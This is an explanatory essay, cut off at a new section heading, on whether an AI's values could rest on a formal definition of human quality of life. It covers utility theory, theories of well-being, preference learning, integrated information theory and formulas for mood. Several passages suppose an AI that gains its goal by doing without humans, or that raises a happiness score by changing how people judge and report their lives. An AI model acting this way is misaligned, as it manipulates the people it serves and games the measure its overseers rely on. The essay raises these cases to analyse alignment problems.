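# Can an AI's values rest on a formal definition of human quality of life?

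## What would it mean to define the human good formally for an AI?

Value specification is the task of stating what an AI system should aim at, precisely enough for the system to act on it. One approach is to work out exactly what makes a human life go well, write the answer in mathematics, and have the AI bring about as much of it as it can. Philosophers call this human good well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. Doctors, economists and social scientists, who have to describe and measure it, usually call it quality of life. A quality-of-life standard is a fixed definition of quality of life that people or machines can use to judge outcomes.

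In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed judging actions by the pleasure and pain they cause, and he thought of both as quantities that could be added. But he wrote for legislators, who already knew what pleasure was and could set a formula aside when it gave an absurd result. If an AI takes its aim from a formula alone, no one uses common sense to interpret the words or reject absurd results. Basing an AI's values on human quality of life therefore requires a formal definition, one written entirely in mathematical or computational terms with no everyday word left unexplained.

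### Utility functions

A utility function is the usual way to express an aim mathematically. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. When results are uncertain, the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would choose a certain 6 instead.

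John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent behaves as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes these conditions. Completeness means the agent can rank any two options, ties included. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity means its preferences shift smoothly as probabilities shift. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

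Representing preferences with numbers requires the first two conditions. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number assigned to A would have to be larger than itself. And because any two numbers can be compared, a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, even if the person it represents has never managed to rank them.

Completeness is the harder condition for human beings to meet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other, yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, adding a small sum of money to one option would decide it, but it doesn't. The paper also cites empirical studies that find such gaps in real people's preferences.

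Some decision theorists reply that gaps in a person's preferences are irrational because others can exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but cannot rank either against B. It might swap A for B, then B for the worse version of A, and end up worse off than when it began. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already given up, a rule that Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have defended. If they are right, a person can have gaps without being irrational, and a definition of the good that fills every gap adds rankings the person never made.

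The theorem also places no limit on what an agent prefers. A machine whose only goal is more paperclips can satisfy all four conditions. For Bentham, "utility" had to do with actual pleasure, but in the theorem it only represents an agent's preferences, whatever they are. What an AI should prefer therefore has to be specified some other way.

### From particles to a choice

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Defining it by other human concepts, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts need defining too. The definition must ultimately be written in the machine's primitives, which are mathematical operators and the addresses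 of memory registers. Bostrom expects the same problem with justice, freedom or human rights.

Large language models have changed this problem but not solved it. They learn from vast amounts of human text, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. Whatever such a model has learned about happiness does consist of primitives, since it is stored as numbers. However, nobody can read a definition off those numbers or check that the learned concept still fits in situations unlike those in the text. Developers can now bypass Bostrom's demand, but a proposal to rest an AI's values on a formal definition still has to meet it.

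Such a proposal has to complete a chain. Write *w* for a full history of the physical world. Out of *w* the definition must first pick the people and the relevant facts about each one's life, *f*₁(*w*) to *f*ₙ(*w*). A second rule, *v*, turns the facts about a life into a value for that life. A third, *W*, combines those values into one:

U(*w*) = W( v(*f*₁(*w*)), …, v(*f*ₙ(*w*)) )

The AI then estimates how likely each *w* is under each action open to it and acts on the expected value of U.

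Each link has its own literature and its own difficulties. If well-being consists in experience, the first rule has to identify felt pleasure and pain from a description of brains, which theories of valence try to do. The second needs an account of what makes a life good, and the third has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Precision in one rule does not make up for vagueness in another. If the value assigned to each life is crude, even an exact rule for adding up those values will not measure the human good correctly.

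### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers have three standard candidates for the rule *v*. Hedonists hold that a life is good to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life is good to the extent that the person gets what she wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems can have well-being, quotes Daniel Haybron's judgement that this has been the dominant account among economists and philosophers for a century. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, improve a life in themselves, which seems to mean that something could be good for you even if you neither wanted nor enjoyed it.

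A case from Fred Feldman shows how much these theories differ. Stoicus is a philosopher who wants peace and contemplation, not sensory pleasure, and he gets exactly what he wants. According to the desire theory, his life is going very well. A hedonist who counts pleasant sensations must score it close to zero. An objective-list theorist would give him credit for the contemplation and perhaps mark him down for having no friends, even if he doesn't miss them. An AI that maximised the hedonist's score would push sensory pleasures on Stoicus, and one that followed the list would find him friends. Only an AI that followed the desire theory would leave him alone.

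Hedonists can amend their view, as Feldman himself does, by treating pleasure as an attitude, the enjoying of something, so that Stoicus's enjoyment of his peace counts in full. This gives the right verdict on Stoicus, but it changes the input of *v* from sensations to attitudes, which are no easier to define physically. Anyone who formalises well-being has to choose between the theories, since each requires a different function of different facts.

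### Why not learn what people prefer?

The desire theory looks the easiest to implement in a machine, because people's choices reveal what they want. AI developers took this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high scores. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) at the Technical University of Munich notes that most widely used systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences amounts to following their values. The case for a standard of the good starts with doubts about that assumption.

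Boltzmann rationality, a common model of choice, allows for human mistakes by making the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β·E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the expected utility of *c*. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The model treats mistakes as random, but human mistakes are systematic. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, for example, and they misjudge small probabilities. A system that treats such mistakes as random will misread them as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a result from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

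Addiction makes it even harder to infer what is good for people from their choices. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a record of choices mixes values with impulse, social pressure and compulsion without distinguishing them. Someone who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether she does so out of ambition or to meet other people's expectations.

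Another problem, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have long raised against economists, is that people adapt to hardship by lowering their wants to match what is available. A woman who has learned to want little, and gets it, scores well on satisfied preferences, so an AI that served those preferences would find little in her situation to improve. Preferences also change while the AI serves them. If moral preferences shift over time, someone has to decide which ones to follow, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that records of choices are not enough to separate changes worth following from those worth ignoring. Yet according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), preference-learning methods, though technically different, share the assumption of one objective whose authority stays constant.

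The obvious fix is to follow the preferences people would have if they were well informed and free of compulsion. This helps when people simply lack information, but Edelman and colleagues point out that a preference ordering doesn't determine what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice. Whoever decides this relies on some view of what is good for people. This is the best argument for an explicit standard, because those who correct preferences already use an unstated one.

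Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, themselves among the critics, instead want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate these norms. They object partly that a utility function assumes all values can be compared on a single scale, and this objection applies equally to learned preferences and to a formal definition of the good. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, comes somewhat closer to a standard by setting a fixed minimum of competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. But these are goals for an AI's conduct, and they do not define a good human life.

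### Definable goals and desirable goals

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would have to specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged. A "goodness" function would need a value for each of more than a googolplex of arrangements (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Nearly all of these contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences offer no guidance about them. Words like "good", "happy" and "meaningful" also come from creatures that evolution shaped for reproduction, so there is no guarantee that these words have exact definitions.

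So he turns to quantities that physics can probably define, and asks whether any would work as a goal. He immediately dismisses the first, entropy, because closed systems increase it without help and end up uniform and unchanging. The next, borrowed from evolutionary fitness, is the share of all matter that takes the form of one organism. That organism could be human or *E. coli*, and even for humans, the share depends on how much matter is in human bodies, regardless of how well people live.

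"Causal entropy", a quantity from Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, is a proxy for how many future opportunities remain open. People care about having opportunities, but a future with many of them can still be terrible. Another candidate is the AI's own ability to predict what will happen, based on Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Human beings are hard to predict, so an AI might achieve this goal more easily in a world without them. The computational capacity of the universe has a similar drawback, because people take up matter that could be used for computing.

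The last candidate is the amount of consciousness, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with a quantity he calls integrated information. Tegmark takes it more seriously, because on most reasonable views a universe without consciousness would have no meaning. Still, he asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are really better than 9 billion happy ones. If each person is equally conscious, the measure favours the 10 billion, because it doesn't measure whether their experience is good.

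His conclusion is that nobody has yet identified a final goal that is both definable and desirable, and that an AI with a merely definable one could probably do better by it without us. The word "yet" matters. He offers a survey of half a dozen quantities and no proof that a better one cannot exist; a measure of consciousness that also took account of pleasure and pain would already escape his counterexample. Much of the difficulty also comes from scope. He grants that winning at chess and driving legally to an address are perfectly clear goals, because context and time are limited. A standard for human lives over the coming decades would have far less to cover than the fate of every particle, though it would still need the words he distrusts. (He has a separate worry, that a goal may lose its meaning as the AI learns more physics.)

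### A quantity, a level or a yardstick

How good a standard has to be depends on how it is used. Suppose a standard scores three plans for a town at 62, 80 and 95. If the score is a quantity to maximise, the AI carries out the third plan. If it is a level to reach, say 75, the second and third plans both pass, and something else, perhaps a vote, decides between them. If it is a yardstick for evaluation, the AI plans by other means and people use the score afterwards to judge how well the AI did.

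An AI that maximises a formal score picks whichever plan scores highest, so an error that inflates the score of one strange plan is enough to ruin the result. If the AI only has to reach a set level, the definition must place outcomes on the correct side of that level, but how it ranks the outcomes above it hardly matters. A definition used as a yardstick can be rougher still, as long as people look at the cases and can overrule it. That protection is fragile, because the yardstick becomes something to maximise once developers train a system to do well on it.

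In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want human flourishing to become a technical target. They complain that current safety work mostly steers systems away from harm and leaves a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". But they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, because they think people should direct their own lives. Their position therefore requires at least one definition of flourishing, but rules out using any definition as the single objective an AI maximises.

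### Where current models get their values

Two of the leading developers guide their models with long documents written in ordinary language. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants them to have. Anthropic defines "good values" as care for others together with the practical wisdom to act on it, and says explicitly that it does not mean a fixed set of correct values. It sets a few hard limits and otherwise prefers judgement to strict rules.

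OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which it uses to train and evaluate its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models instead follow a ranked set of instructions, because if OpenAI trained them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very large scale. OpenAI does not expect more capable models to make the Model Spec unnecessary, because it thinks intelligence alone does not settle how to trade one value against another.

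Edelman and colleagues criticize texts of this kind, arguing that a string of words leaves open what values are and how they fit together, and that vague principles then need patching for each new situation.

Research on aligning AI with human values usually relies on utility functions without defining the values they are supposed to represent. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 much-cited papers in the field and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described "values". They also found that 82 percent used preferences as a substitute for values, 90 percent treated values as measurable, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation.

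The exact percentages are uncertain. The reviewers started from four well-known papers on training with human feedback or preferences and drew their sample from works of 2016 to 2024 that cite them, so part of the tilt towards preferences comes from how the sample was chosen. They report overall agreement between annotators of about 85 percent, but their figures for the individual questions average nearer 70. On whether a paper defines value, annotators agreed 75 percent of the time, with a kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by chance) of only 0.22. Most of these papers probably do leave the term undefined, but it is less clear whether the share is 79 percent or 65.

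### Five tests

Anyone who wants to fill that gap with a quality-of-life standard has to answer five questions about it. All five need good answers if an AI is to maximise the standard, but some answers can be weak if the standard is used only for measurement.

1. Can anyone define it? The whole chain from physical facts to a value has to be written out, with no word such as "happiness" left for the reader to interpret.
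2. Can anyone measure it? A definition may be exact and still be useless if nobody can find out what value it gives to an actual person's life.
3. Is it complete? Everything that makes a life good must have a place in it, since the AI gives no weight to what is missing. This goes beyond completeness of preferences, which an agent can have while ignoring half of what matters.
4. Does it combine across people? The values of different lives need a common scale, and a rule for what to do when one person's life can improve only at another's expense.
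5. Does it survive optimisation? A standard that sorts ordinary lives sensibly may fail once a capable system searches through every possible outcome for the one with the highest score.

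## Can the felt quality of experience be described mathematically?

To derive a value from a physical history, hedonists must first identify pleasure and pain in a description of brains. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or see red. The most important of these for a quality-of-life standard is valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. People who reject hedonism also need to account for valence, since hardly anyone denies that agony makes a life worse.

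### Structure and explanation

A mathematical account of experience might try to describe its structure, that is, which experiences resemble each other and which feel better than others. A separate task is to explain why a physical state feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all.

The structural task has gone well for colour. When people judge which colours look alike, their answers fit a three-dimensional space of hue, saturation and brightness, in which orange lies between red and yellow. Researchers could draw this map without a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't fully capture what seeing a colour is like. Suppose that since birth a woman has seen green where others see red, and red where others see green. She would still call tomatoes red, and her judgements of likeness would produce roughly the same map, although her experience is different.

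In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" for the difficulty of explaining felt experience in physical terms. A complete account of the nerve signals from a burned hand explains why the hand pulls back, but it seems to leave open why the burn hurts.

A utility function doesn't require anyone to close that gap. It needs a scale of valence and a rule that assigns each brain state a score on it, much as people could build good thermometers before physicists knew what heat was. The scale does have to be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose three experiences score 20, 50 and 90. An even chance of the worst or the best averages 55, so an AI would choose it over a guaranteed 50. If the best experience should have scored 70, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 45 and the AI should refuse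 it.

An explanation of why certain states hurt still matters indirectly. A rule fitted to healthy, awake adults may fail for an infant, a patient under anaesthesia or a brain altered by some future technology, and the explanation would let researchers work out whether the rule still applies in those cases instead of guessing.

Valence gives a mathematical model more to work with than colour does, because it has much closer ties to behaviour. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, identifies four features of valence that recur in the literature. Pains and pleasures motivate us directly, feel like our own, and can be traded off against each other. They also make us want to change the experience itself, as when injured fish give themselves painkillers. If someone's pains and pleasures had been swapped at birth, she would presumably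 seek out burns and avoid meals, and her parents would notice.

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, the source of the measure of consciousness that Tegmark considered as a goal for AI, is among the most fully worked-out mathematical theories of experience. Tononi reasons from experience to the brain. As *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* explains, he looks for features that every conceivable experience must have and asks what a physical system would need to have them. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* lists these features. An experience exists, exists for the one who has it, is specific, forms a whole, has definite limits, and has parts that relate to each other. Critics such as the philosopher Tim Bayne dispute that these are self-evident truths from which a theory can start.

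Each feature then becomes a requirement on a physical system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) starts from a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for every present state. For each candidate set of units, the theorist works out which past and future states the set's present state most strongly implies, then calculates how much of this information is lost when the set is cut into parts. The loss is the set's integrated information. In this theory, a set is a seat of consciousness if it has more integrated information than any set that overlaps with it.

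As a simplified example, suppose two on-off units, A and B, each copy the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. Cutting the link from A to B, so that B receives random noise, lowers the probability of that next state from 1 to ½, a loss of one bit. If each unit copied only itself, a cut between them would change nothing, and under the theory they would be two separate systems. The full calculation covers causes as well as effects and uses the cut that makes the least difference.

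The next stage describes what the experience is like. For every subset of units, the theorist works out which causes and effects it specifies (a "distinction") and how these overlap (the "relations"). Together they make up what Tononi and his colleagues call the Φ-structure. According to *Mechanism Integrated Information*, the subjective experience of a conscious system is identical to this structure. The paper notes that each added unit doubles the number of potential distinctions. A system of 20 units has about a million subsets, and one of 300 has more subsets than the observable universe has atoms. Nobody can carry out the calculation for a human brain, with its tens of billions of neurons.

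Even a perfect calculation would not yet give the AI a value. The total amount of structure measures only how much consciousness there is, which is why Tegmark doubted it as a goal. Feelings are supposed to appear in the shape of the structure, where "the alarm is displeasing" would be one relation among many. But a utility function needs a rule for calculating a degree of pleasantness from that shape, and the theory has no agreed rule for this.

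### The 2025 test

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested Tononi's theory against a leading rival. Global workspace theorists hold that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Tononi expects consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count as failures, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

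The 256 participants watched for a few set targets while viewing faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and activity from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. They tuned their analysis on a third of the sample and kept the rest for the actual test.

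The test covered three predictions, one of them about where the brain holds information on what a person sees. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy using signals from the electrodes at the back of the cortex, and could do so for about as long as the image lasted. With signals from the prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70 percent accurate, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Information about which way an image faced was present in the back of the cortex but mostly missing from the front, which counted against the workspace theory.

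The theories also made predictions about how brain activity would track the duration of an experience. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally absent. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that weak instruments can't explain this, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the images appeared. Activity in parts of the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image, as Tononi expected. He also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised with one another throughout, but they did not. That failure matters more for his theory than the successful prediction, because the theory makes consciousness depend on how the parts of a network are connected.

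The consortium declined to name a winning theory, and workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test planned in non-human primates and mice. Tononi is a co-author.

Researchers also disagree about whether integrated information theory is testable. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, partly because experiments of this kind test its claims about brain areas, not its core idea. Ferrante and colleagues grant that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that a theorist could respond to bad results by tying the theory to different brain areas.

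Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty in 2019. In principle, an engineer could replace a network that has feedback loops with a larger one-way network that responds to every input in the same way. By Tononi's measure, the original may be conscious, but the replacement has no integrated information and so isn't. Both would describe their experience in the same words, so no test that relies on reports could show that Tononi is right about the replacement. His supporters answer that scientists should first check the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody doubts, and then extend it to other cases by inference. The theory recently failed one of its own predictions, which shows that parts of it can be tested, so "pseudoscience" seems too harsh. But nobody has yet tested the claim that experience is identical to a Φ-structure.

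None of the predictions were about valence, so even if all of either theory's predictions had been right, nobody would have learned how to tell a pleasant experience from an unpleasant one.

### Valence as symmetry

Michael Johnson, who later co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, tried to supply the missing rule in *Principia Qualia* (2016). He assumes that every experience corresponds to a mathematical object whose features match it exactly. Tononi's Φ-structure is an attempt at such an object, though Johnson thinks Tononi's theory needs repair. Johnson's own hypothesis, the symmetry theory of valence, is that the pleasantness of an experience is the symmetry of its mathematical object. He means this as an identity, as water is H₂O, so it should hold for any conscious system, whatever it is made of.

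A symmetry is a change that leaves an object looking the same. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations and four reflections. A rectangle that isn't square has four, and an irregular shape has only one, which is not moving it at all. Musical consonance roughly illustrates Johnson's idea. Two notes whose frequencies are in a simple ratio form a short repeating pattern, and most listeners find them more pleasant together than two notes that clash.

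Johnson can't calculate the object for a real brain, so he makes predictions about what should accompany symmetry. Symmetrical data contain repetition, so a computer can compress them into a smaller file. Recordings from a brain in a pleasant state should therefore compress better than recordings from the same brain in an unpleasant state, provided the person is equally conscious in both. He also predicts that regular, harmonious patterns of electrical stimulation will feel better than irregular ones of the same strength.

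These are real predictions, but the condition about equal consciousness is hard to meet. Brain activity becomes very regular in deep sleep and in some epileptic seizures, when people may feel nothing. Researchers would have to correct for the amount of consciousness, which nobody can compute for a brain. If the prediction failed, Johnson could blame the correction or the use of file size as a stand-in for symmetry. The theory has had no test comparable to the one for Tononi's theory.

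Johnson's proposal also needs more work before it could serve as a scale. Counts of symmetries start at one and have no negative values, so someone must decide where unpleasantness ends and pleasure begins. Large objects can have more symmetries than small ones, and it isn't clear whether a richer experience should score higher for that reason alone. Still, the proposal has the form a formal definition requires. If it were true and someone could compute it, an AI could work out the valence of any state without asking the person in it.

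### Valence as reward and surprise

Most computational accounts link valence to its function. Campero collects 13 conditions that researchers have proposed for valence. Two of them centre on reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour in response to a numerical reward. In one, pain is the internal signal that drives this learning. In the other, the agent has a "critic", which judges how good things are and accounts for liking, and an "actor", which chooses what to do and accounts for wanting. In other accounts, emotions arise from the brain's predictions about the state of the body and from errors in those predictions.

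No condition of this sort seems sufficient by itself. A ten-line program can learn to get through a maze by subtracting a point for every wrong turn, and few people believe that the program feels pain when it does so. Campero leaves open which of the conditions are necessary or sufficient. The accounts are more plausible as descriptions of what pleasure and pain do in creatures that are already conscious.

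The most precise formulas are based on prediction error, the difference between what happens and what the agent expected. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes, so that a person feels good when life has lately gone better than expected. *Navigating Uncertainty* describes a version by Eran Eldar and Yael Niv in which mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, compressed to between −1 and 1. The model also multiplies each reward by a constant raised to the power of the current mood, so mood changes how large the reward seems. If the constant is 2, a prize of 10 seems like about 14 when mood is 0.5 and about 7 when it is −0.5.

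### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested the idea on people's reports. Volunteers chose again and again between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, which gave a score from 0 to 100. This equation predicted the scores:

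Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + *w*₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + *w*₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the rounds *j* from the first to the current round *t*. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they chose that instead, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the outcome minus the expected value. The weights *w* and the forgetting factor γ differ from person to person. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of older rounds.

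In an example with simple, invented values, a player has a baseline *w*₀ of 50, weights of 5, 4 and 8 points per pound, and a forgetting factor of 0.6. She plays three rounds.

| Round | What happens | CR | EV | RPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes a certain £1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins £2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, gets nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 |

After round 2 the equation gives 50 + 5(0.6) + 4(1) + 8(1) = 65. After round 3 it gives 50 + 5(0.36) + 4(0.6 + 1) + 8(0.6 − 1) = 55. She has £3 both times, but her predicted happiness is ten points lower after round 3 because the last gamble disappointed her.

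The volunteers behaved in much this way. The 26 people whom Rutledge and colleagues scanned started with £20, had £28.51 on average after 150 rounds, and ended no happier than they began. When fitted to each person separately, the equation explained an average of 47 percent of the variation in their ratings. The mean forgetting factor was 0.61, so a reward from five rounds earlier had 8 percent of the effect of one just received. Two more laboratory groups, of 22 and 21 people, gave similar results, as did 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. The weights from the scanned group predicted the ratings in these other experiments much less well, typically explaining a little over 23 percent of the variation.

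Later work has mostly supported the equation as a description of ratings in gambling tasks. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a preregistered replication of *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) added a term for gradual drift in mood. The resulting model explained 64 to 69 percent of the variation in three datasets and 47 percent in a clinical one.

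The equation has done less well as an account of what happiness depends on. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The players could see how much each car would pay, but had to learn from experience which was more likely to win. In this game, happiness depended on how surprising the win or loss was, regardless of the size of the prize. A player who gave her car a 20 percent chance and saw it win had a prediction error of 0.8, whether the prize was large or small. The central variable in the 2014 equation had turned out to be a proxy that predicted happiness in one kind of game, while a different variable predicted it better in another.

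Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested 163 volunteers twice, two weeks apart. Each person's baseline mood and sensitivity to outcomes were reasonably stable. But when the researchers simulated people who weighted gains and losses differently, their method kept selecting a simpler model that omitted this difference. Turning an equation for mood into a utility function requires knowing how a loss compares with a gain, which these experiments can't reliably recover.

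Bad news can also lead to a good mood. Rutledge and colleagues apply their equation to an airline that warns its passengers of an even chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay. If an hour of delay counts the same as a pound in the example above, the warning lowers a passenger's happiness by 12 points and the relief raises it by 16. She ends up happier than if her flight had left on time with no announcement. The researchers add that the scare might harm the airline in other ways, but an AI that maximised happiness as calculated by the equation would have no reason to take those harms into account.

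### Porter's objection

All these formulas depend on someone already knowing which numbers stand for feeling good. Mitchell Porter based an objection to plans for safe AI on this point in a 2012 online essay, *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*. He imagines an AI scientist that learns about the world by searching for the simplest system of states and transitions that could have produced its data. It can discover that X probably came from Y, and Y from Z, but it represents each state only as a position in a network of causes and effects. The AI could have a perfect causal model of a man with a burned hand and still be unable to identify one of the variables as pain. Porter writes that it "would have to be told that state X is 'pain'."

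Porter accepts that programmers could give an AI a rule that assigns feelings to physical states. The AI could then reason about pain, even kinds that no human has felt. But he worries that the programmers will get the rule wrong. An AI's observations will eventually conflict with a false theory of physics, but he argues that no observation will expose a false theory of which states hurt, because it makes the same causal predictions as the true one.

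Functionalists deny that the AI lacks any fact. They hold that to be in pain is to be in a state that injury typically causes and that leads to distress, avoidance and attempts to make it stop. An AI that has found this state has found pain, even if it has never used the word. A commenter on Porter's essay compared this to a list of the thousand brightest objects in the night sky, which can include Venus without using the name "Evening Star".

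This answers Porter only if functionalists can specify the role exactly, and Campero's 13 conditions show how far they are from agreement. Real cases can also meet some of the candidate conditions and not others. People with pain asymbolia, a rare effect of brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. Their state plays only part of pain's usual role, and a formal definition must either include or exclude it. Campero also mentions that philosophers disagree about when a physical process carries out a given computation. On a loose enough reading, a wall or a falling leaf carries out any computation.

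Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish go further. They think the brain misrepresents its own workings, so that experience seems to have private qualities that science can't capture, when it has none. If they are right, there is no extra fact for the programmers to pass on. But then the boundary of suffering may depend partly on where people choose to draw it, as with what counts as a table. Two illusionists could know everything about a crab's brain and still disagree about whether it suffers. An AI would need an exact boundary, and its designers would be making a moral choice when they set it.

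The most promising reply comes from the history of physics. Physicists began with sensations of hot and cold, built thermometers that roughly agreed with them, and found a theory that explained why the thermometers worked. In that theory, the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, which nobody had deduced from the word "temperature". Physicists then used the theory to predict how gases behave, correct people's sensations, and calculate temperatures inside stars. Researchers could come to accept an identity between valence and some brain quantity in the same way. The AI would still need a few human labels at the start, as Porter says, but later evidence could correct them.

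Saul Kripke pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Physicists could separate heat from the feeling of heat and leave the feeling for someone else to explain, but pain can't be separated from how it feels, because any state that feels like pain is pain. A theory of valence therefore has to account for the feeling itself, and people can learn about each other's feelings only through what they say and do. The identity could still be true, but nobody can check it against an independent instrument for feelings, so more of its support has to come from how much it predicts.

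### What human reports can support

A formula that predicts people's ratings is good evidence about the ratings of similar people in similar conditions, and that is enough for many purposes. Rutledge and colleagues suggest asking patients how they feel at intervals during a medical procedure and modelling the answers. A hospital could use the results to choose the less distressing of two methods, and a patient can say so if the model is wrong about her.

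The same evidence is much weaker for anyone who can't report their experience. A formula based on surprise and another based on symmetry might fit adults' ratings equally well but give different results for a newborn baby, a patient under light anaesthesia or a fish. More ratings from adults would not show which formula was right. Researchers could narrow the choice with other evidence, such as which situations an animal will work to avoid and whether painkillers change its behaviour. A quantity that predicted reports, choices and the effects of drugs across many species would be a much stronger candidate for valence than anything now available.

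Reports also leave the scale uncertain. A move on the slider from 50 to 60 may not reflect the same change in feeling as a move from 80 to 90, and two people who both choose 70 may not feel equally well. Answers even depend on when someone asks. Patients remember a painful procedure as less unpleasant if the doctor prolongs it with a milder ending, even though they were in pain for longer.

An AI that maximises the formula adds a danger that a hospital doesn't face. To set the slider, a person notices how she feels, compares it with other times, and picks a number, but nobody has described this process exactly. If scientists have checked the formula only against that number, they can't tell whether a change in the score reflects a change in the feeling or in the process. A powerful AI could then raise the score by altering how people judge and describe their lives, and people's reports, which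 would normally reveal the error, would agree with the formula.

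## Can a person's quality of life be expressed as one number?

Suppose scientists could reliably score how a person feels at any given moment. The rule *v*, which turns the facts about a life into a value, would still have to combine the scores for all its moments into one number. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the "hedonimeter", that records the height of a person's pleasure as a curve over time. The person's happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line. An hour at height 6 and two hours at height 3 have the same area, so they count as equally good.

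Some of Edgeworth's contemporaries doubted that pleasure could be measured in numbers. A reviewer in 1871 complained that nobody could say the pleasures of a beefsteak and a glass of beer were in a ratio of five to four. Most economists came to agree, and in the twentieth century they inferred utility from people's choices instead of trying to measure pleasure.

### Adding up moments

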